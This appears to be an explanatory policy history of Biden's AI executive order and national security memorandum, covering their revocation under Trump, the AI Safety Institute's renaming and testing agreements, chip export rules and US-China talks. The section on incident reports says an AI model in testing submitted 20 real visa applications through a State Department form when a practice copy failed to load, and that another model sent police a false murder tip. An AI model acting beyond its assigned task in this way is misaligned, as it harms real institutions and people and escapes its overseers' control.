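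In his speech the next day, Sullivan said the United States was concerned that China used AI to repress its population, spread misinformation and undermine the security of America and its allies, according to Reuters' *US concerned about China’s use of AI* (2024). The new directive was partly meant to address those concerns. He also wanted to offer developing countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure, which he said would not protect sensitive data.

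Biden may have left China's name out because he wrote the memorandum as general guidance for agencies, which had to report on their progress every year for at least five years. An instruction to protect AI companies from foreign spies, for example, applies to Russian spies as well as Chinese ones. Diplomacy is another possible explanation, since Biden was still negotiating with President Xi Jinping, but his administration had named China in the 2022 chip controls.

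### The classified annex

Biden described the annex in one sentence of the memorandum. An official on the White House press call said the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats".

The annex also assigns tasks to agencies, and Biden told the heads of seven departments and agencies to report each year on these and all their other tasks under the memorandum. In the order, he had asked for a memorandum that would direct continued action against adversaries' use of AI. The public text contains little such direction, so most of it is probably in the annex.

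The secret annex may also cover export controls. When a reporter asked about them, an official said the memorandum emphasised the importance of maintaining them and adapting to attempts to get around them, but the public text does not mention export controls. The official may have been referring to the annex or to the memorandum's general aims, which include keeping the lead in chips. Given what officials said in public, the annex very probably names China, but its contents are secret.

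### Whether different administrations could have written them

One panellist thought the memorandum read like the work of a different administration from the one that wrote the order and the earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Gregory Allen relayed the remark at CSIS in December 2024 and asked Buchanan whether there had been a major turning point.

Buchanan answered with a line from Walt Whitman, "We contain multitudes", and insisted that the same people had written the documents and that the documents were consistent. He also pointed out that the Blueprint and the chip controls both came before ChatGPT, so the administration had been working on rights and on competition with China from early on.

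There is a good deal of support in the texts for his claim of consistency. Biden cited the order about a dozen times in the memorandum and adopted its definitions. Some ideas are almost identical. He wrote in the order that American leadership is "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and in the memorandum that success would be "measured not only by the preeminence of United States technology" but also by leadership in developing international norms. Whoever drafted the memorandum either helped write the order or had read it closely.

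The documents also had different purposes. Biden excluded national security systems from the order's rules for agencies' use of AI and left them to the memorandum. The order deals with places such as hospitals and schools, while the memorandum instructs agencies such as the National Security Agency, so battlefield command would be out of place in the first and tenant screening in the second. Experts at CSET, Buchanan's former think tank, likewise concluded in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that the memorandum's three pillars "closely follow and advance" the administration's earlier policies.

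In the memorandum, Biden sometimes gave new reasons for policies already in the order, so the documents' different purposes do not fully explain how they differ. In the order, he asked for faster visas for AI experts in a section on innovation and competition, so that "the companies and technologies of the future are made in America". A year later he declared admitting such experts a national security priority. Both documents also support a programme that gives academic researchers access to computing power. In the order it is one of a set of measures to promote innovation, while in the memorandum its stated purpose is to keep American research competitive.

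The panellist had therefore noticed a real change, though mostly in how Biden justified his policies. This is compatible with Buchanan's answer, since the same staff can make a different case to a different audience. New people may also have joined the drafting and brought their own priorities. The wording cannot show which explanation is right, because government staff routinely copy language from earlier documents they had no part in writing.

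### The argument that safety speeds progress

Buchanan based his reply to Allen on the general claim that "you can go faster when you go safer". His main example was the railways, where companies and the government had worked together on standards that cut accidents and let trains run faster. He said the same was true of aviation.

The engineering behind the railway example is sound. A train's safe speed depends on how quickly it can stop, so better brakes let it go faster. Signals let a railway run more trains on the same track. In both cases, the safety equipment removes what was limiting performance.

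Safety tests for AI work less directly. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may make a hospital or an army more willing to use it, but does not make it better at writing software. Clear rules may also encourage cautious officials to experiment. Buchanan's argument is therefore stronger for the adoption of AI than for its development, which fits the memorandum's emphasis on adoption.

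The history of railways and aviation also complicates his case for voluntary standards. He said the rules that had helped earlier technologies were "usually non-regulatory", like the administration's own. But Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers on American trains in 1893, after many railways had been slow to install them, and the federal government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since the 1920s. Both industries are good evidence that safety and speed can go together, but not that companies will achieve both without being compelled to.

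Buchanan also made the order sound gentler than it was. He called the administration's approach a "light touch" with no regulation of AI, but in the order Biden had promised "rigorous regulation" to make sure AI complied with federal law and had required the largest developers to report their safety tests. Buchanan was speaking a month after Trump's election, to an audience that included people hoping to influence the next administration, so he had reason to stress the parts that Republicans might keep.

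The texts give some support to the idea that safety increases speed. Biden wrote in the order that realising the benefits of AI "requires mitigating its substantial risks", and in the memorandum that tests and standards underpin the adoption of new technologies. But he also recognised that safety measures can sometimes limit those benefits or slow the use of AI. He wanted the order's safety measures to address risks "without unduly reducing" the benefits of AI, and in the memorandum he told agencies to create waivers that balance safeguards against the need to use AI in critical missions.

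### Talks with China in 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi began discussing AI near San Francisco in November 2023, soon after Biden signed the order. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the two leaders had stressed the importance of detailed talks between their governments. Sullivan then spent 12 hours with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Bangkok the following January. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Future U.S.-China Relations*, these were the first high-level talks since the November meeting.

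Buchanan was among the American officials who met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. He described the meeting as candid and constructive, but said the two sides did not agree on everything. He saw value in meeting and keeping lines of communication open. He did not say what either side had proposed.

The two governments also found some common ground at the United Nations, where China was one of about 120 co-sponsors of an American resolution on AI. The General Assembly adopted it unanimously, and Buchanan told CSIS that it was the Assembly's first resolution on AI. It drew broad support partly because it was general and did not require any country to limit what it built.

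In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), given in Beijing that August, Sullivan said the United States and China would work towards another round of talks on AI safety and risk. He then said the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against it, without unduly limiting trade or investment.

In November 2024, three weeks after signing the memorandum, Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden conceded little, because his framework for national security agencies already had a stricter rule. The understanding covered only the decision itself, not the steps that inform it, and included no way to verify compliance. Its main value was that China had publicly accepted the same principle.

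### How talks fitted with chip controls

American officials treated the talks and the chip controls as separate. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that none of the conversations with China had changed the controls. He recalled Biden telling steelworkers in Pennsylvania that Xi had complained about the restrictions. By that account, Biden replied that he knew what China was using the chips for and would not allow it.

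This position is coherent because two countries can both want to avoid a nuclear weapons accident, or to keep terrorists from making a virus, while each tries to limit the other's military power. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated arms control agreements with the Soviet Union while restricting Soviet access to technology.

However, the approach gave China reason to suspect American motives, because the United States was asking it to discuss the safety of its most advanced models while trying to stop it from building them. Chinese officials could reasonably have wondered whether questions about safety were also a way to learn about their capabilities. Biden was not offering to relax the controls in return for openness, so the talks were most likely to succeed on subjects where both sides would benefit without concessions.

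Buchanan did not want to copy the Cold War in every respect. Allen asked him about COCOM, a group of Western allies in which any one member could veto a sale to the Soviet bloc. Buchanan doubted that the United States needed such a system. He preferred that it act first and then persuade allies to follow, as it had with the chip controls.

### The case for treating AI as a contest

The case for competing with China rests on what AI can do for armed forces and intelligence services. If one country's agencies can find software flaws or analyse intelligence much faster than another's, they may gain an advantage that is hard to reverse. An American government that ignored this possibility would be relying on China to ignore it too. Biden also argued in the memorandum that losing the country's technological edge would harm human rights and democratic norms worldwide, as well as American security.

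The competition also extends to other countries. American companies want to build data centres in the Gulf, and Buchanan told CSIS that the administration was trying to allow some of this while keeping chips from reaching a Chinese military data centre. Officials wanted to know where the chips were going, who would use them and how many there were. If the United States refused all chip sales to these countries, they might turn to Chinese suppliers and adopt Chinese rules along with the equipment.

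A lead could also help with safety. Suppose testing and repairing a dangerous model takes three months. A country that is a year ahead can wait that long and still be nine months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would fall behind. On this view, a government that wants time for safety should first secure a comfortable lead.

### The case against the race framing

Critics reply that a country in a race seldom feels it has time to spare, even when it leads. If officials believe that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will gain a lasting advantage, they will see each month of testing as a month given to the enemy. Companies can use the same argument against rules they dislike. The rival's government hears the same rhetoric and speeds up its own work, which seems to confirm the original fear. Both countries may end up with less safety than either would have chosen if it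 could trust the other to wait.

The memorandum contains some evidence for this concern. Biden asked agencies to adopt AI with "responsible speed", but warned that delay would mean losing ground to competitors. He also left developers free to refuse tests of their frontier models. However, he ordered classified tests for nuclear and cyber risks. National security staff had access to expertise and money that a civilian safety programme would have struggled to get, so concern about foreign threats sometimes strengthened safety work.

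Another objection is that "race" misdescribes the competition, because countries adopt general-purpose technologies over decades and can benefit from one another's inventions, whereas a race has a finishing line and one winner. The word also encourages officials to compare each country's best model, though it may matter more how well ordinary hospitals, factories and military units use older ones. Buchanan made a similar point when he warned that a lead in chips would be wasted if agencies did not use the technology.

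Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead can also do damage. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, though the United States was ahead. Buchanan did not encourage that kind of alarm about AI. In a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network, Tammy Haddad asked him whether he worried that China would overtake the United States, and he answered "No". He acknowledged that China could concentrate its computing power in one place while American companies divided theirs, but thought the American advantages in talent, chips and engineering outweighed this.

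The disagreement depends partly on whether China would slow down if the United States did, and on whether either government could verify that the other had slowed down. American restraint would mainly reduce American influence if China would press ahead regardless, but it might make both countries safer if China is speeding up largely because it fears being left behind. The talks in Geneva were too brief and too private to provide much evidence either way.

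Buchanan spoke about these issues at Harvard in January 2026. In its notice for the event, the Berkman Klein Center asked what the national security view of AI obscures, and whether "race" is "even the right paradigm" for competition with China. The organisers' questions are weak evidence that Buchanan had changed his mind. In office he had usually spoken of "competition" with China, a word that leaves more room for talks than "race" and does not imply an end point.

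## What was revoked after January 2025 and what survived

By the end of 2026 neither document was in force. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The memorandum lasted about 19 months, most of them under Trump, who replaced it on June 5, 2026. Agencies continued some of the work they had begun under the two documents, usually under new names and with companies taking part voluntarily rather than because the law required it.

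| Provision | What happened to it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. | No legal force |
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | The duty ended with the order. | Federal testing of models is voluntary. |
| OMB's rules for agencies' use of AI | OMB replaced them in April 2025. | The new rules keep extra safeguards for high-impact uses. |
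| Council of agencies' chief AI officers | Trump kept it. | Active, with new members and priorities |
| Framework for screening DNA orders | Trump told OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace it. | Screening is still federal policy, but Trump sets the terms. |
| The memorandum | Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. | No legal force |
| Framework for national security agencies | Trump rescinded it with the memorandum. | A new policy was due by September 3, 2026. |
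| AI Safety Institute | The administration renamed it twice. | It has testing agreements with leading developers but no permanent head. |
| Rule on worldwide chip exports | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. | Companies never had to comply. |
| Order on AI data centres | Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025. | His own order covers the same subject. |

### The last week of the Biden administration

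On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, often called the diffusion rule. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. Every other country, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Governments and companies that accepted American security conditions could get more.

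The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report.

Buchanan had discussed chip sales to the Gulf at CSIS a month earlier, but his role in writing the rule is unknown. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would burden companies and treat dozens of friendly countries as second-class partners. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and his hosts wanted far more chips than the rule would have allowed.

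On January 14, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on federal land that companies could lease for very large data centres. The companies would pay for construction and supply enough clean power to match their use, and the centres were meant to be running by the end of 2027. Buchanan's office had been working on permits and electricity since the previous summer, so he very likely contributed, but no public account describes what he did.

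Trump left this order in place for six months. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025. On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's order and signed one of his own, which kept Biden's policy of building data centres on federal land and the push for faster permits but dropped the clean-power condition. The Energy Department chose four sites the next day.

### The end of the reporting duty

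Trump revoked the 2023 order in a directive that cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, without singling out any of the 2023 order's provisions. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect reports from developers. The department never finalized its proposed rules on quarterly reports and on foreign customers of cloud services. Trump himself had ordered identity checks for those customers in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and Biden had built on that order.

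Revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, on which Biden had relied. A later president could order similar reports if Congress renews the Act's powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also still has the answers companies gave to the January 2024 survey, though they describe models that are now several generations old. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which federal officials adopted in 2023, remains in California's law and now has more legal effect there than at the federal level.

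### Work that agencies had finished

Trump could end the order, but agencies had already written reports, hired specialists and published guidance under it. His advisers reviewed this work, and the results varied by subject.

In April 2025, OMB replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must still have chief AI officers, list their AI uses, and test and monitor systems that could seriously affect people. The emphasis changed more than these requirements did. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, call Biden's approach "governance-led adoption" and Trump's "adoption-led governance". Under Biden, an agency had to show that it could manage a system's risks before using it. Trump's officials treat risk management as one consideration among several, and they judge chief AI officers mainly by whether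 they get systems into use.

The council of chief AI officers, which Biden had created to coordinate agencies, also survived. Denford and colleagues identified 17 members under Biden and nine under Trump, and found that the newer group leaned towards cybersecurity and operations. They report that 89 per cent of Trump's members had come from government jobs, against 19 per cent of Biden's. But they classified Biden's members by their job before joining the council and Trump's by their current job. Anyone representing an agency on the council works for the government, so this method would produce a gap even if the two groups had similar careers.

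Civil rights policy changed more. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another without proof of intent. Most complaints about biased software are of this kind, because software has no intent and a landlord, for example, may not know why a screening program rejects a tenant. The Fair Housing Act and similar laws still apply, but federal officials became much less likely to enforce them in the way Biden's order had encouraged.

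Screening of synthetic DNA had support in both parties. In a May 2025 order on biological research, Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace Biden's framework and asked for stronger means of enforcing it. Enforcement had been a weak point of the original, which applied only to buyers with federal research grants.

### The memorandum and its framework

Trump's advisers could have ended the memorandum in early 2025. Their review covered it because Biden had commissioned it in the 2023 order. They left it in place, and it formally bound agencies for more than a year even though it took its definitions from the revoked order.

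Trump settled the status of Biden's 2024 memorandum in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House text "hereby rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework that Biden published with the memorandum, but "associated guidance" almost certainly covers it, because Biden issued the framework to carry out the memorandum. Neither the memorandum nor the framework has bound any agency since that date.

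It is less clear whether the policies that individual agencies wrote to comply with the framework are still in force. Trump told agency heads to update their policies after new guidance appeared, which suggests that he expected the old ones to remain in use until then. He gave the head of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for sensitive government networks, 90 days to issue a new AI policy, and asked them to keep it as close as they reasonably could to the civilian rules in M-25-21. Those rules retain some of the safeguards that OMB wrote under Biden, so a few of those safeguards may return to the national security agencies through the new policy.

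The White House gave its reasons for the change in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The first charge presumably refers to the passages on bias and human rights. The second is harder to match with the text, because Biden had asked for simpler purchasing rules so that more companies could sell to the government. The fact sheet does not identify a provision that favoured a single supplier.

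Many of the tasks in the new memorandum would have fitted into the old one. Trump told agencies to:

- buy the most advanced models and simplify procurement
- share data and models with one another
- recruit outside experts and train staff to use AI
- help developers protect their technology, through threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises
- follow further instructions in a classified annex.

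Trump added a demand that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two senior White House officials within 30 days.

The biggest loss was the detailed safeguards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump's NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. The text supports this criticism. Trump forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law,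 but he does not list high-risk uses or say what an agency must check before it adopts one.

One of the rescinded rules concerned human control of nuclear weapons, which the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention. The principle still has some support in law, because Congress had declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. But Biden's rule was more specific about the steps that inform the decision.

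The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as speeding up AI adoption and revoking "certain restrictions" from the Biden years. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups NSPM-11 with an executive order that Trump signed three days earlier and sees a more cautious, "custodial" attitude in both. His reading fits the executive order better than NSPM-11, which does require testing and human control of military systems but removes more safeguards than it adds.

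### The AI Safety Institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its title. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had just adopted "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

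The centre's main activity, testing companies' AI models, continued under each name. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (Nusca, 2026). It therefore had access to more companies' models under Trump than under Biden.

The centre's formal position weakened when Trump rescinded the memorandum that had served as its charter and named no one to take over its duties. The commerce secretary is not among the 15 officials to whom he addressed NSPM-11, and neither of his two June directives mentions the centre. It now depends on the Commerce Department's general powers and on companies' willingness to take part.

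The US centre for AI safety has a small staff and budget for its work. According to an Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

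In the same report, the Associated Press cited two unnamed former officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar story from The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but they agree that the White House was gaining control of the centre.

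Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The institute had also reported to Biden's White House under the memorandum, so the end of publication matters more than the contact itself. When a testing body publishes its results, outsiders have some chance of noticing if officials have changed them.

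### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump returned to the issue of testing frontier models because of their hacking abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it only to selected partners. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, federal agencies and companies around the world then rushed to get access, and the treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with heads of financial firms.

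For a few weeks, the administration considered stricter rules than Biden's. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before their release. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, a power Biden had never claimed over AI.

The White House planned a signing ceremony for an order on May 21, with technology executives present, but cancelled it at the last minute. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser, a role roughly like Buchanan's, reportedly dismissed the draft as something that "doomers" wanted. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over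 China.

He signed a milder version on June 2. It let companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cybersecurity and barely addresses other dangers. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.

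| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biology | Those that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
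| What the government receives | Plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, hacking, control of tools and self-replication | Hacking |
| Computing clusters | Owners report them | No provision |
| Lead agencies | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

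In 2026 the government again became interested in seeing models before their release, and Trump went further in one respect, because a company that takes part lets officials examine the model itself. A threshold based on a model's abilities also avoids the main weakness of one based on counting operations. But someone has to test a model to learn whether it qualifies, and a company that does not want to know can decline.

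The June order did not restore the compulsory element. Trump stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licence or permit for new models. Officials also no longer receive early warning when a company plans a training run. The order does not deal with biological weapons, which were prominent in everything the Biden administration wrote about frontier models.

Trump's scheme has more in common with Biden's 2024 memorandum than with the 2023 order because it uses voluntary access and classified NSA tests. Trump signed the scheme three days before he rescinded the memorandum.

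*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the June order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. At most, it was the first among the president's own directives, since the centre in the Commerce Department had already been making testing agreements for weeks. CSIS concludes that the order mainly extends an existing practice to more agencies and may not change what developers do.

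Members of Congress were divided on whether a voluntary scheme was enough. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who wanted to make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory". He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would require developers to take part in tests run by the Energy Department. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. In contrast, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warned of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use the order's open-ended text to gain control over AI development.

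### The demand for incident reports

Thierer's suspicion gained some support in October 2026, when Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website during testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and used it instead. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

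The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had announced a few days earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its leaders said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. The officials called the process "not optional" in their full statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

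This is the closest the Trump administration has come to Biden's reporting duty. Biden's rule applied only to companies with the largest models or computing clusters, and was meant to inform the government about a powerful model before anything went wrong. The task force has asked every AI company to report after something goes wrong.

Its legal basis is much less clear. Biden had cited a statute that lets the government demand information, while the task force cited a national security obligation and a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Curi and colleagues note that the task force named no penalty for a company that doesn't report. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, then got the job of designing a reporting process. Hoefer reports that the incident-handling practices NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the next day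 were voluntary. A company with large government contracts may still feel it has little choice but to comply.

### Where the staff went

The four officials most often named in accounts of the two documents had left government by the spring of 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that Buchanan became a professor at Johns Hopkins and Reed went to Common Sense Media. Tarun Chhabra, who had led technology policy on the NSC staff, joined Anthropic to run its national security policy. Elizabeth Kelly left the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and also went to Anthropic, where she works on uses of AI that benefit the public.

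Their choices were fairly typical, except that a larger share of them went into industry. Pirate Wires, a technology publication unsympathetic to Biden's policies, looked up 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI and found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. It describes them as waiting for a chance to write national policy again. Chhabra and Kelly's move to Anthropic gave new material to critics who had already alleged that the company was too close to Biden's officials.

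White House staff leave less behind for their successors than department officials do. By law, a president's records go to the National Archives at the end of the term, so Buchanan's successors did not inherit his files. They also lacked his knowledge of whom to call in each agency. Kelly and Chhabra left knowing how officials judge a model's risks, which is useful to a company whose models those officials test.

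The departments kept what they had put into regulations and contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security still had its rules on chips and the staff who understood them. The Energy Department and the NSA kept their classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, which no one could take to a private job. The testing agreements were between companies and an agency, so they remained in place after the people who had negotiated them left. The AI Safety Institute was more vulnerable because it was new and a few specialists provided much of its value. The Associated Press reports that people left the institute but doesn't say how many.

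The adviser's job also changed. Buchanan ran no agency and had to persuade agencies to act. By October 2026, Trump's lead official on AI was Jay Clayton, who also runs an agency as director of national intelligence.

### Buchanan's forecast of continuity

In December 2024, a month after Trump's election, Buchanan told CSIS that he expected "far more continuity than not" in AI policy. If he meant that the documents would survive, he was wrong. Within 17 months of taking office, Trump had revoked or replaced the 2023 executive order, the 2024 memorandum and the data-centre order, and his officials had abandoned the chip-export rule.

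The forecast is more accurate if he meant the subjects of policy. Both administrations wanted quick military adoption of commercial AI, data centres on federal land, tests of frontier models and protection for developers' secrets. Government use of AI has continued to grow. Denford and colleagues count 961 federal AI contracts in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their systems on its classified networks, the kind of adoption Biden's memorandum had called for.

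Trump kept the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and their basic aim, but he was more willing to make exceptions. In 2025 he let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue, and that December he said he would also allow the more powerful H200. Selling China better chips as American ones improve looks more like the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022.

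Anyone who checked the forecast in mid-2025 would have found mostly breaks with Biden's policies. A year later, Nusca wrote that Trump's team was about to adopt many of those policies. His evidence was three testing agreements and an order still under discussion, and the order became weaker before Trump signed it. Hassett's comparison with the FDA suggests that some officials would have gone further than Biden if the president had let them.

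The return to testing is also poor evidence that Biden's documents persuaded anyone. Trump's officials acted after a company showed them a model that could break into most computers, and officials with no knowledge of the earlier policy might well have taken similar measures. Trump's officials did inherit an office with staff, test methods and existing agreements, which let them act faster than Biden's team could in 2023.

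Buchanan was therefore about half right. The parts of his policy that survived were mostly those that companies accepted voluntarily or that helped agencies use AI. Most of the duties it imposed on developers, or on agencies to protect people's rights, did not survive.

### The Klein interview

In March 2025 Buchanan defended the Biden administration's record on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Klein thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive within two or three years.

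He thought the policies were small compared with that prediction. He asked why officials had done so little if they believed that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was so close. Nearly everything was voluntary, and the government had only required companies to share safety data. Apart from export controls, nobody seemed able to explain what should happen.

Buchanan replied that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. He asked for "intellectual humility" and said one could consistently expect a great change soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He singled out chip controls as a measure worth taking early to buy time. He said institutions such as the AI Safety Institute would help the next administration manage the technology, and that it would have to decide how much to regulate.

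Later events support part of this answer. Trump's team faced that decision in the spring of 2026 and used the testing agreements. But the foundation was easy to remove, because Biden had built it from directives that a successor could cancel, and no statute backed the institute. Buchanan could not have passed a law himself, and Congress showed little sign of agreeing on one. Klein's complaint still has force, since the one duty that Biden imposed on developers was among the first things revoked.

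### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of claims about AI, attacked the premise that Klein and Buchanan shared. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, gave AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving within two to three years. He listed abilities that he thought language models still lacked:

- applying an abstract rule to cases unlike those in their training data
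- reasoning reliably with abstractions
- keeping track of individuals and facts about them without making things up
- understanding complex sentences.

He had published the same list in a book in 2001. No one had found a principled solution to any of these problems in the quarter century since, so he thought it very unlikely that all of them would be solved within three years. He also pointed to the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 and to a small OpenAI model that could not reliably multiply 20-digit numbers.

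Marcus was kinder to Buchanan than to Klein and praised Buchanan's appeal to humility, which he read as doubt about when the technology would arrive. Klein wrote to him that Buchanan had probably meant doubt about what to do. Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. Buchanan's words support Klein's reading, because he spoke of a technology that was "coming pretty soon".

Marcus's forecast runs to March 2028, so it has not yet failed, but his confidence looks misplaced. AI systems have since made very rapid progress in mathematics, programming and scientific research, including on problems that need the kind of abstract reasoning he thought was missing. GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to later progress because developers soon found other ways to improve their models. His concern about reliability has held up better. The model that filed real visa applications instead of practice ones was capable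 enough to find another way to finish its task, but nobody had asked it to file real ones.

Marcus also argued that the policies Buchanan and Klein discussed, such as export controls and heavy infrastructure spending, rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near. This is true of some data centre spending, which makes sense only if demand for AI keeps growing quickly. The objection is weaker against the chip controls, which Commerce had justified by existing military uses. It does not apply to Trump's order of June 2026, since officials who disagreed about AGI could all see that Mythos was good at breaking into computers.
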